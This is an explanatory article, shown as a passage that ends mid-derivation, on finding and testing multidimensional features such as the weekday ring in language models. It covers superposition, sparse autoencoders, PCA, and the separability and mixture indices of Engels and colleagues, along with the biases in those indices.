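# Finding and testing multidimensional features in neural networks

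## What a multidimensional feature is and why it is hard to find

A multidimensional feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents with two or more numbers that only make sense together, such as a position on a circle. The best-known example is the day of the week. In several language models, the internal vectors for "Monday" through "Sunday" lie around a ring in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Most methods for reading a network's internal states look for one number at a time, each along its own straight line, so they can miss a ring. Researchers have therefore built separate methods for finding such shapes and for checking that they are not accidents of the data or the plotting. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by analyzing their internal computations.

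### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token position, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, the list has 768 entries, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, written as a function from inputs to one or more numbers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) stresses that a feature's value depends only on the text. For example, anyone can say whether a passage is a question without examining a network, but how the activations represent the answer has to be determined empirically.

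The usual hypothesis gives each feature a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the activation as a weighted sum,

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m ,$$

where $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the given input and $a_i$ is a fixed vector, the direction of that feature. Early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. A recent version, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), adds that the values must be non-negative and that at most $K$ of them may differ from zero on any one input. In other words, only a few features are active at a time.

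That sparsity matters because a model seems to need far more features than it has dimensions. If all feature directions had to be perpendicular, 768 dimensions could hold at most 768 features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial sparse data and found that they stored extra features along directions that were only roughly perpendicular, which is known as superposition. This causes interference, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most $k$ features are active at once, a number of dimensions of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough to store $m$ features and read each one back, within a fixed error, by a single linear projection. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

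For anyone looking for one particular feature, superposition is a nuisance, since thousands of others overlap with it. The standard tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. In the form that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, it approximates each activation as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i , \qquad f_i(x) \ge 0 .$$

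Each unit $i$ of the SAE, called a latent, has an activation strength $f_i(x)$ and a decoder direction $d_i$; $b$ is a constant offset. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. Many latents had a readable meaning, such as text in Arabic script. The design assumes one direction per feature, but Bricken and colleagues already suggested that some features might be higher-dimensional "feature manifolds".

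### Why one direction cannot hold the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave concrete examples of multidimensional features. They grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and found rings for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The days cluster at the corners of a heptagon.

An idealized version puts day $k$, counting Monday as 0, at the point $(\cos 2\pi k/7,\ \sin 2\pi k/7)$ of a plane. Projecting that point onto a direction at angle $\varphi$ gives the single number $\cos(2\pi k/7 - \varphi)$. Along the direction that points at Monday, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday score −0.22, and Thursday and Friday score −0.90, so the seven days have only four distinct values. Turning the direction slightly towards Tuesday separates the pairs but puts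 the days in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. No angle gives seven distinct values in calendar order. A network could space the days evenly along a line in the right order, but then Sunday and Monday would lie at opposite ends. With two coordinates, Sunday is next to Monday, and "three days later" is the same rotation from any starting day.

Rings are easy to overlook partly because a single direction can still detect one point on the ring. Along the direction that points at Tuesday, Tuesday scores 1 and every other day scores at most 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 gives a perfect Tuesday detector. A researcher could build a working detector like this for each of the seven days and never learn that the days have an order.

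In real activations, Engels and colleagues found that the weekday points varied most in intensity, meaning how strongly the feature was present, and that the ring appeared in the next two dimensions. The ring is larger where the feature is stronger, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

The question "How many dimensions does the feature have?" is therefore ambiguous. Neuroscientists, who found rings in brain recordings well before anyone saw them in language models, distinguish two kinds of dimension. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of continuous variables needed to locate a point on the shape. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the shape.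 A ring has intrinsic dimension 1, since one angle fixes the point. Its embedding dimension is 2 if it lies flat, and may be 3 or more if it is warped. In mice, for example, the activity of the cells that track head direction traces out a ring that Jazayeri and Ostojic compare to a twisted elastic band.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar twisted curve in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, which it needs to predict where the next break falls. The count is a single number, yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a curve that winds through about six dimensions.

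| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 |
| Weekday ring, at fixed intensity | 1 | 2 |
| Weekday ring with varying intensity (cone) | 2 | 3 |
| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | about 6 |

A linear probe can also fit a multidimensional feature well, as the character count shows. Gurnee and colleagues fitted one, an ordinary regression from the activation to the count, and it reached an R² of 0.985, close to a perfect fit. This score does not show that the model stores the count along a line, because the probe needs only one direction along which the curve advances steadily, whatever the curve does in the other five dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the extra bending keeps different counts distinguishable without giving each its own dimension.

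Researchers call such curves and rings "feature manifolds". In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth shape with a strict definition, and nobody has shown that real activations meet that definition. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word is used partly by convention and partly in the hope that it fits.

### The dispute over "linear"

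The weekday feature is a ring, so it is non-linear in the sense that it isn't a straight line. But the ring lies in a plane through activation space, and a plane is a linear subspace, so the feature is also linear in another sense. The title of Engels and colleagues' preprint did not distinguish the two senses, and people argued over what, if anything, they had refuted.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, partly blamed the 2022 definition for combining the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah proposed using "linear" only for the mathematical behaviour, which has two conditions. Features that occur together must add their vectors, and a more intense instance of a feature must be the same vector made longer. Representing Monday as a vector and Tuesday as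 the same vector at twice the length would break the scaling condition, since a strong Monday would look just like a faint Tuesday.

The weekday ring can meet both conditions. Each day is then a ray from the centre. A point moves along its ray when intensity changes and round to another ray when the meaning changes. Together, the rays form the cone that Engels and colleagues had plotted. Olah thought mathematical linearity was by far the more important of the two claims. Researchers can adapt most existing interpretability work with little change if some features have several dimensions, but they have to start again on basic matters, such as how to read a network's weights, if vectors do not add and scale.

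Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. Their revised text splits the linear representation hypothesis into two parts: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that the model's state is a sparse sum of such representations. They dispute only the first part, which is a narrower and better-supported position than the original title suggested. They explain in a footnote that by "non-linear" they had meant "not one-dimensional", and the paper is now titled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

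Olah left open what makes a multidimensional feature a single feature, since any such feature can also be described as a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. The note proposes continuity as evidence. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, then the points between the days are meaningful. Engels and colleagues ran nearly this test on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very late on Monday". The late phrases shifted towards the following day and the early ones towards the day before. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a plot of fourteen phrases at one layer.

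### Principal component analysis

Nearly every picture of a ring in this literature comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the flat subspace that best fits a cloud of points. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and subtract their mean $\mu$ from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)(x_j-\mu)^{\top}$, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together.
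3. Find the eigenvectors of $C$, the perpendicular unit vectors $v_k$ that satisfy $C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$, and sort them by $\lambda_k$ from largest to smallest. These are the principal components, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along $v_k$.
4. Keep the first few components and plot each point by its coordinates $v_k \cdot (x_j - \mu)$. The share of the variance that component $k$ explains is $\lambda_k$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

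For the seven idealized weekday points, the first two eigenvalues are both ½ and the rest are zero. The first two principal components therefore explain all the variance, and the plot is a regular heptagon. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, the choice of axes within the plane is arbitrary, so one run may put Monday at the top and another may put it at the left.

PCA ranks directions only by variance. Few tokens in ordinary text are weekdays, so the weekday plane contributes almost nothing to the total variance and will not appear among the leading components. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing which activations to analyze before running PCA. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at each character count and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance in those averages. Bhalla and colleagues wrote template sentences in which little besides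 the concept changes.

Choosing how many components to keep takes judgment. Jazayeri and Ostojic report that 80% of the variance is a common cut-off in neuroscience, and warn that most methods overestimate dimension when the data are noisy. Keeping too few components is also risky. Olah cautioned that even when the leading components give a clean picture, the rest may not be noise, because they may be what separates neighbouring points. As a compromise, *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) recommends using PCA to reduce the data to a small flat space that can still hold the whole shape, then using non-linear methods to find the curve inside it.

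### Discovery, testing and the two ways to go wrong

To discover a multidimensional feature, one has to find its subspace without knowing where to look. A 768-dimensional space contains infinitely many planes, and because of superposition, most of them mix unrelated features. SAEs help less than one might hope. Bhalla and colleagues show that an SAE can represent a curved shape compactly, with a few latents that span its subspace and fire together on every point, or tile it, with each latent covering one stretch. The SAEs they examined mixed the two approaches and used many redundant latents per shape, so someone who reads latents one by one sees only fragments.

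Once researchers have a candidate, they test whether its shape is real and whether it is one feature. Showing that it fills a plane doesn't settle the second question, because latitude and longitude also fill a plane but could be two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

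A false positive is a shape that a researcher mistakes for a multidimensional feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how easily this could happen. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each chunk of Wikipedia text, and trained a small network to compress each yes-or-no list into 1,000 numbers and then rebuild it. Each month was by construction a separate one-dimensional feature, but the directions for the twelve month words formed a ring because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. PCA on the raw word lists, with no network involved, also produced a ring. A circle of months is therefore weak evidence for a single circular feature, although the rings in language models may arise differently.

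A miss is a real multidimensional feature that the search fails to find. Misses are harder to count because nobody has a list of what a model contains. Engels and colleagues found few features they could interpret beyond the calendar rings and did not know why. They may have failed to understand some of their candidates, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, or their clustering may have been too weak. There may also be few such features to find.

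## Statistical criteria for a feature that cannot be split

Engels and colleagues use probability to determine whether a candidate is one feature or several. They run many inputs through the network, keep those on which the feature is active, and treat its values as samples from a probability distribution. Whether the feature can be split depends only on the shape of that distribution.

### The definition

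Take a feature $\mathbf f$ with $d$ dimensions. Engels and colleagues allow any rotation $R$ and any shift $\mathbf c$, and then cut the coordinates into two groups:

$$R\,\mathbf f+\mathbf c=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf a\\ \mathbf b\end{pmatrix}.$$

The feature is irreducible if no choice of rotation, shift and cut makes the cloud either separable or a mixture, and reducible otherwise.

A separable cloud satisfies $p(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=p(\mathbf a)\,p(\mathbf b)$, so its two parts are statistically independent. The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of places named in a text. Both are present whenever the text names a place, but if knowing one doesn't help to guess the other, Engels and colleagues see no need to count them as a single feature.

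A mixture satisfies

$$p(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=w\,p_1(\mathbf a)\,\delta(\mathbf b)+(1-w)\,p_2(\mathbf a,\mathbf b),\qquad 0<w<1,$$

where the two terms do not overlap. The symbol $\delta(\mathbf b)$ fixes $\mathbf b$ at zero. On a share $w$ of the inputs, then, the points lie in a smaller flat space where only $\mathbf a$ varies, and on the rest they lie somewhere else. The example here is the breed of a dog, with one axis per breed. A poodle has the value 1 on the poodle axis and 0 on all the others, an arrangement known as a one-hot encoding. The breeds never occur together, so nothing is lost by treating each as its own one-dimensional feature.

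Any Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution is separable. Rotating it onto its principal components makes the coordinates uncorrelated, and uncorrelated coordinates of a Gaussian distribution are independent. A multidimensional feature whose values followed such a distribution would therefore count as reducible, however the network used it.

Taken literally, the mixture formula also covers every feature with finitely many values, including an idealized week in which each day is a single point. A line through the Monday and Tuesday points contains two sevenths of the data, and the other five days lie off it. Engels and colleagues accept that real features will rarely meet either condition exactly, and they replace the yes-or-no definition with two measures of degree.

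### The two indices

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all the allowed rotations:

$$S(\mathbf f)=\min_R\, I(\mathbf a;\mathbf b).$$

Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another. To calculate it, sort the points into a grid. If the cell in row $j$ and column $k$ holds a share $p_{jk}$ of the points, the whole row a share $r_j$ and the whole column a share $s_k$, then

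$$I=\sum_{j,k}p_{jk}\,\log\frac{p_{jk}}{r_j\,s_k}.$$

The result is zero when the variables are independent. It is in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if the logarithm is natural (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The separability index is awkwardly named, because a high value means that the feature does not separate.

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band:

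$$M_\varepsilon(\mathbf f)=\max_{\mathbf v,\,c}\;\mathbb P\!\left(|\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f+c|<\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f+c)^2\big]}\right).$$

In two dimensions, $\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f+c=0$ is a straight line, and the square root is proportional to the points' typical distance from that line. Engels and colleagues set $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the band extends a tenth of that distance to either side. A band near the edge of the cloud is wider than one through the middle, since most points are further from it. If many points fit into some band, they lie close to a lower-dimensional space, as many points of a mixture do. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a low mixture index and a high separability index.

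### How to compute them

Engels and colleagues compute both indices only for point clouds in a plane, where a single angle specifies any rotation. They compute the separability index as follows.

1. Subtract the mean, divide by the root mean square length of the points, and multiply by $\sqrt2$, so that a round cloud has variance 1 along each axis.
2. Clip the data to a square of side 6 centred on the origin.
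3. Rotate the cloud to each of 1,000 angles.
4. At each angle, count the points in a grid of 40 by 40 cells. Dividing by the total gives the shares $p_{jk}$, and adding these up along each row and column gives $r_j$ and $s_k$.
5. Compute the mutual information from these frequencies, and keep the smallest value over all angles.

The mixture index needs a different search, because a point is either in the band or out of it and a small movement of the band usually changes nothing. Gradient descent cannot work with a score like that. Engels and colleagues soften the edge of the band with a sigmoid function $\sigma$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Let $u$ be a point's distance from the centre line of the band, divided by the root mean square distance of all the points, so that the point is inside when $u<\varepsilon$. The softened score is

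$$M_{\varepsilon,T}=\mathbb E\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-u}{T}\right)\right].$$

They adjust $\mathbf v$ and $c$ over 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, using all the data at each step, while the temperature $T$ falls steadily from 1 to 0. At the end the edge is sharp again, and they count the points inside. On artificial data this took about a minute per cloud on an ordinary processor.

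Either search can miss the best answer, which makes a feature look more irreducible than it is. Gradient descent may settle on a band that is only locally best, making the mixture index too low. A grid of angles can miss the exact angle at which two parts separate, making the separability index too high.

### What known shapes score

Engels and colleagues tried the estimators on four artificial point clouds. In one, 63.96% of the points fit in the best band (the mixture index), so they judged it a likely mixture. Its smallest mutual information across angles (the separability index) was about 0.37 bits, which they call a medium value. Another passed both tests because only 17.84% of its points fit in the best band and its mutual information was large at every angle. The other two had mixture indices of 7.94% and 25.90%, and both had separability indices under 0.5 bits, which they describe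 as small.

In the published version of their paper, Engels and colleagues report a mixture index of 47.5% and a separability index of 0.95 bits for the weekday cluster in GPT-2 small. This is hard to reconcile with the artificial examples, because they call the cloud at 25.90% a likely mixture but present the weekdays, at nearly twice that figure, as a likely irreducible feature. They base this on the weekdays having done better on both indices than typical clusters from the same model. That comparison supports ranking clusters against each other, as they did with 1,000 of them, but it gives no fixed value at which a feature becomes irreducible. They concede in their limitations that the indices give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

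Such scores are easier to interpret alongside those of simple shapes, which can be calculated exactly. Except for the weekday row, the figures in the table were calculated directly from the two formulas at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and Engels and colleagues do not report them.

| Cloud of points | Mixture index | Separability index |
|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian | 8% | 0 bits |
| Uniform circle | 22% | grows without limit as the cells shrink |
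| Corners of a regular 12-gon, equal shares | 25% | 1.58 bits |
| Corners of a regular heptagon, equal shares | 29% | 1.95 bits |
| Weekday cluster in GPT-2 small (measured) | 47.5% | 0.95 bits |
| Twelve one-hot categories in 12 dimensions | 92% | at most 0.41 bits |

For points on a circle, the fraction inside the band depends strongly on where the band is placed. If the circle has radius 1, a band through the centre extends $0.1\times\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.071$ to either side. The circle crosses this band steeply, so the band contains only 4.5% of the points. Near the rim, the circle runs almost parallel to the band. A band centred 0.887 from the middle extends 0.113 to either side, just reaching the edge of the circle. It contains every point whose coordinate in that direction exceeds 0.773, which is $\arccos(0.773)/\pi\approx22\%$ of the circle, so even a perfect ring does not score close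 to zero.

The separability of a perfectly thin circle has no finite value. One coordinate determines the other up to its sign, so their exact mutual information is infinite, and any histogram estimate depends on the cell size.

### Twelve categories that pass as a ring

The paper gives a plain set of categories as an example of a reducible feature, and the mixture index detects this in the full space. With twelve equally common categories, each on its own perpendicular axis, we can take $\mathbf v$ along the first axis and set $c=0$. Every category except the first then has value 0, so the band holds 11/12 of the points, or 92%. No band can hold all twelve categories, because their distances from its center cannot all be less than a tenth of the root mean square distance.

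Now project the same twelve points onto a plane, sending category $k$ to

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{12}\right).$$

This is a perpendicular projection apart from an overall change of scale, and it produces a regular 12-gon. The best band now covers three neighbouring corners out of twelve, so the mixture index drops from 92% to 25%, close to the 22% of a true circle. The separability index is 1.58 bits, well above the 0.95 bits for the weekdays. By both measures, the twelve unrelated categories now look like an irreducible ring.

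Engels and colleagues run their tests on two-dimensional projections from principal component analysis. When categories are perfectly symmetrical, every plane explains the same amount of variance, so the choice of plane is arbitrary, but a slight tendency for neighbours to occur together is enough to make the plane that shows a ring explain the most. Prieto and colleagues' toy network is an example, since it stored each month as a separate feature and still produced a ring of months.

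The share of variance in the plane is a partial check. Once centred, the twelve one-hot points spread equally over 11 dimensions, so any plane holds only 2/11 of their variance, about 18%. A flat ring of constant size would have all of its variance in one plane.

One could also compute the mixture index in the full space of the cluster, since gradient descent on $\mathbf v$ works in any number of dimensions. But this would probably reject some real rings too, because the band's width adjusts to the cloud's spread along $\mathbf v$, however small. If the weekdays form a large ring and each day also has a tiny offset in its own direction, a band can exclude one day by its offset and contain the other six, for a score of 6/7. Random scatter within each day would lower that score. The full-space index gives a small offset the same weight as the ring, and the planar index ignores the offset, so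 a careful report would give both indices and the share of variance in the plane.

### Small samples inflate the mutual information

A histogram makes independent variables look dependent, because random unevenness in the cell counts registers as mutual information. The size of the effect follows from a standard approximation: an entropy estimated from $N$ points in $K$ occupied cells is too low by about $(K-1)/(2N)$ nats. Mutual information is the entropy of each coordinate added together, minus the entropy of the pair. With 40 cells per coordinate and 1,600 for the pair, it is too high by up to about

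$$\frac{1599-39-39}{2N}=\frac{1521}{2N}\ \text{nats}.$$

Engels and colleagues include neither the formula nor a correction for it in their description of the method. The formula gives 0.76 nats (1.1 bits) at $N=1{,}000$ points, 0.11 bits at 10,000, and about 0.01 bits at 100,000.

The formula assumes that every cell contains some points, so for small samples it is an upper estimate. For 1,000 points from a round Gaussian, a calculation that allows for empty cells gives about 0.75 bits at any one angle. Taking the minimum over 1,000 angles reduces this somewhat. Even so, a perfectly separable cloud of that size would score close to the 0.95 bits of the weekdays.

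Clusters of different sizes can therefore be compared only after correcting for the inflation or drawing the same number of points from each. Equal samples do not remove the problem entirely, because the inflation grows with the number of occupied cells, and a diffuse cloud occupies many more cells than seven tight clumps with the same total number of points. An uncorrected ranking favours rare, diffuse clusters, which are the most likely to be noise.

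In a parallel case from speech research, *Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech* (2026) reports less than 0.15 nats of mutual information between groups of acoustic features that reflect different aspects of speech, such as emotion and pathology. Earlier work reported 0.69 to 1.96 nats, using estimators that can be biased or unstable when the data have many dimensions. The choice of estimator may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is large enough to change the conclusion about whether two groups are independent.

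The fixed cells can also hide a real dependence. If a ring is squashed until it is twenty times as long as it is wide, its short axis extends only 0.1 to either side of zero after scaling. Each cell is 0.15 wide, so the short coordinate falls into two columns of cells. These columns distinguish only its sign, which is independent of the long coordinate, so the estimated mutual information drops to about zero. The ring then looks separable, even though rescaling an axis does not change the true mutual information.

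### Parts that are not perpendicular

Whitening the cloud, which means rescaling it to have the same variance in every direction, would prevent this second error. Whitening is a routine step in independent subspace analysis, an older branch of signal processing that tries to divide data into independent groups of variables. The field's definition of "irreducible" closely resembles that of Engels and colleagues. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis calls a random vector $X$ irreducible if it cannot be written as $X=A(Y,Z)$, where $Y$ and $Z$ are independent, smaller random vectors and $A$ is an invertible matrix.

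Here $A$ may be any invertible matrix, so the independent parts need not be perpendicular, whereas Engels and colleagues allow only rotations. The difference matters in practice in a network with superposition, where feature directions are often not perpendicular.

Suppose a network represents a verb's tense (past or present) by adding or subtracting one vector, and its number (singular or plural) by adding or subtracting another of the same length. Suppose also that tense and number are independent, and that both values of each are equally likely. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the four possible points form a square, and the separability index is 0. If the vectors are 60 degrees apart, the points form a rhombus, and no rotation separates tense from number. Direct calculation then gives a separability index of 1 bit and a mixture index of 50%. The weekdays score 0.95 bits and 47.5%,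 so these two indices barely distinguish them from a pair of unrelated grammatical features.

The angle is realistic, because Engels and colleagues looked for candidates in Mistral 7B by linking latents whose decoder directions lie within 60 degrees of each other. Their clusters therefore group the kind of directions for which the rotation-only test fails. Whitening turns the diamond back into a square, and a rotation can then separate the parts. Whitening a two-dimensional cloud takes almost no compute.

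Theis also proved that any random vector with a finite covariance divides into irreducible independent parts in only one way, apart from their order and changes of coordinates within each part. Gaussian parts are the exception. The coordinates of a round Gaussian stay independent under any rotation, so the theorem groups all Gaussian parts into a single block and leaves it undivided. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches another proof of uniqueness, also requiring that the parts cannot be divided again. If a cloud is made of independent parts, two researchers with enough data should therefore find the same ones.

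Recent work also examines how much freedom to allow the transformation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for separate blocks of coordinates that serve two chosen functions of the network. It compares three kinds of transformation: reordering the neurons, rotating the space, and applying a general invertible matrix. It limits how much the invertible matrix may stretch some directions relative to others. Because a layer always carries information unrelated to the two functions, it also sets aside a third block for that information.

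### The verdict depends on the inputs

The probabilities in the definition depend on both the text and the network. Latitude and longitude may be nearly independent in a corpus that covers the whole world. In a corpus about Iceland, where most towns lie along the coast, the coordinates would trace a rough ring, so the separability index would rise even though the network had not changed.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* shows that no criterion based on activations alone can separate two features that always occur together in the data. One of its examples is a person whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk. If their vocabulary were small enough, they might invent a single word for "sidewalk-tree" and notice the mistake only when they saw a tree by itself.

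The same paper gives a condition that removes the ambiguity, at least for one-dimensional features. Suppose that at most $K$ features are active at once, and that the inputs are rich, meaning roughly that every combination of $K$ features occurs with freely varying strengths. Then the set of features is unique in the sense that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries for one input. It therefore makes sense to test a candidate on text in which its supposed parts can vary separately.

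Real text is some way from this ideal. In the paper, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs on five text collections, using the vectors that two large embedding models produce for whole texts. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across any two collections. For directions from principal component analysis, the share was mostly zero and at most 15%. A good share of the features an SAE finds therefore reappear when the corpus changes, but a researcher can't assume that any particular feature will.

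Engels and colleagues note a related limitation, which is that their definition is purely statistical. A network might combine latitude and longitude to compute distances, even though the two are independent in the data. It might also treat the points on a ring as separate labels and never use their order. They considered a definition based on changing the activations and observing the output, but it requires a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted a criterion that could search for features without one. The indices are better suited to selecting candidate features than to determining how a network uses them.

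Some of these disputes may have no single answer. In a 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah asks whether one set of one-dimensional features can be a more natural description of a multidimensional feature than the other possible sets. For a ring, there may be no such set. Continuity, the evidence Olah favours, would also affect the indices. Engels and colleagues point out that their definition does not require values between the days of the week, but that such values would lower the mixture index by filling the gaps between the clumps.

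### Beyond the plane

For clusters with more than two dimensions, Engels and colleagues project onto principal components 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, and average the scores. This keeps the computation manageable, but a ring that lies in components 2 and 4 does not appear in any of these planes, and averaging weakens the score of a clear ring in one plane if the other three show no clear shape.

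The histogram method needs much more computation and data in three dimensions. Splitting a three-dimensional feature into a line and a plane takes two angles, so trying 1,000 values of each requires a million rotations. A grid with 40 cells per side has 64,000 cells. By the same approximation as before, keeping the inflation below 0.1 nats requires about 7,600 points in two dimensions and about 310,000 in three.

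Independent subspace analysis can avoid the search. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* proves that, for certain distributions, it is enough to run ordinary independent component analysis, which looks for single independent directions, and then sort those directions into groups. Theis's algorithm works similarly. It computes a set of matrices from fourth-order statistics of the whitened data, finds a rotation that makes them all as diagonal as possible, and reorders the coordinates so that the remaining non-zero entries form blocks. In a test on 100 noisy artificial 40 by 40 matrices, it recovered the sizes of all ten blocks, which ranged from 1 to 6, without being given them in advance.

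These methods do not transfer directly to a whole layer of a language model. They assume there are no more independent directions than dimensions, which superposition violates, so they work best inside a candidate subspace that another method has already found. The computation also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Theis's simplest version uses $n^2$ matrices for $n$ dimensions, or 589,824 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

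*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the whole space at once. The method starts with many small perpendicular subspaces and learns a rotation that brings each point as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. Huang and Hahn reason that if a subspace holds one group of features that never occur together, its points lie along a few lines and so have close neighbours. A wrong division combines features from different groups and scatters the points. During training, the method regularly estimates the mutual information between pairs of subspaces, using distances between neighbours rather than a histogram. It divides each estimate by the pair's combined number of dimensions and merges the pair if the result is above a threshold, so this method also requires someone to choose a cut-off.

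In an artificial test, Huang and Hahn stored 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time, and the method recovered the groups almost perfectly. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the contents of one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was in a single subspace, on a scale where values near 1 mean that one subspace carries nearly all of it. The average over five tests was 0.71, compared with 0.38 for the better of two divisions based on principal components and 0.21 for a random rotation.

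Huang and Hahn suggest that each of their groups can be seen as one irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues. For plain categories, however, the two criteria lead to opposite conclusions. Because dog breeds never occur together, Engels and colleagues count them as reducible, while Huang and Hahn count them as one unit, much as a programmer would use a single variable for the breed. Theis's definition also lacks a mixture condition, so mutually exclusive categories can form one irreducible part. If such categories are treated as one unit, the twelve months belong together whether or not they lie on a ring.

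*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses a different standard, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a given accuracy. It trains an SAE variant whose units are blocks of $b$ directions that switch on and off together. The description has four parts: which blocks are active, the coordinates within them, the remaining error, and the dictionary itself, whose bits are spread over all the data. If $k$ out of $G$ blocks are active, identifying them takes $\log_2\binom{G}{k}$ bits. An ordinary SAE with the same number of directions, and as many of them active, has to identify each active direction separately, which takes $\log_2\binom{Gb}{kb}$ bits. With 1,000 blocks of three directions and ten blocks active, the block SAE needs about 78 bits for this part and the ordinary SAE about 239.

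Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and that blocks beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried. But grouping directions shortens the description most when they are active together, whether or not their values depend on each other. Latitude and longitude would therefore tend to share a block, although Engels and colleagues would split them.

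Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions each block uses, using the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. It levelled off at around three, even when they allowed each block 16 dimensions. This supports one of the explanations Engels and colleagues offered for finding so few features, that most features may need more than two dimensions, although the evidence comes from images, not text.

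In their study of InceptionV1, an older image model, one 16-dimensional block responded to curves of every orientation, and its output traced a closed loop as the curve turned through 360 degrees. The loop went round once in a plane that held 59% of the variance, twice in a second plane that held 18%, and three times in a third that held 12%. All three motions follow the same angle, so they belong to one feature that needs at least six dimensions. A planar test on pairs of principal components would examine each motion separately and could not show that a single angle drives them all.

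## Grouping latents by the direction of their decoder vectors

The separability and mixture indices can only score a candidate that someone has already isolated. Engels and colleagues find candidates by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and treating each group as a possible multidimensional feature. This works only if the SAE uses many similar latents to represent a ring, even though two directions are enough to span the ring's plane.

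### Why an SAE might use many latents for one circle

Training penalizes total activation strength, and two perpendicular latents need more of it to reconstruct most points on a circle than one latent pointing directly at the point would. For a point at distance 1 from the centre, halfway between the two directions, each latent must contribute a strength of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A third latent pointing in that direction needs a strength of only 1. Each added direction reduces the total strength needed to reconstruct some stretch of the circle, so an SAE with spare latents can lower its loss by spreading them around the circle.

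Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a version of this. They start with a decoder that already contains perpendicular unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_d$ spanning the feature's subspace, and they spread the inputs evenly over a sphere of fixed radius. The loss is half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total activation strength. The penalty makes each strength fall short of the exact value by $\lambda$, so on inputs where every basis latent is active, the remaining error is

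$$r=\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{d}\pm v_k .$$

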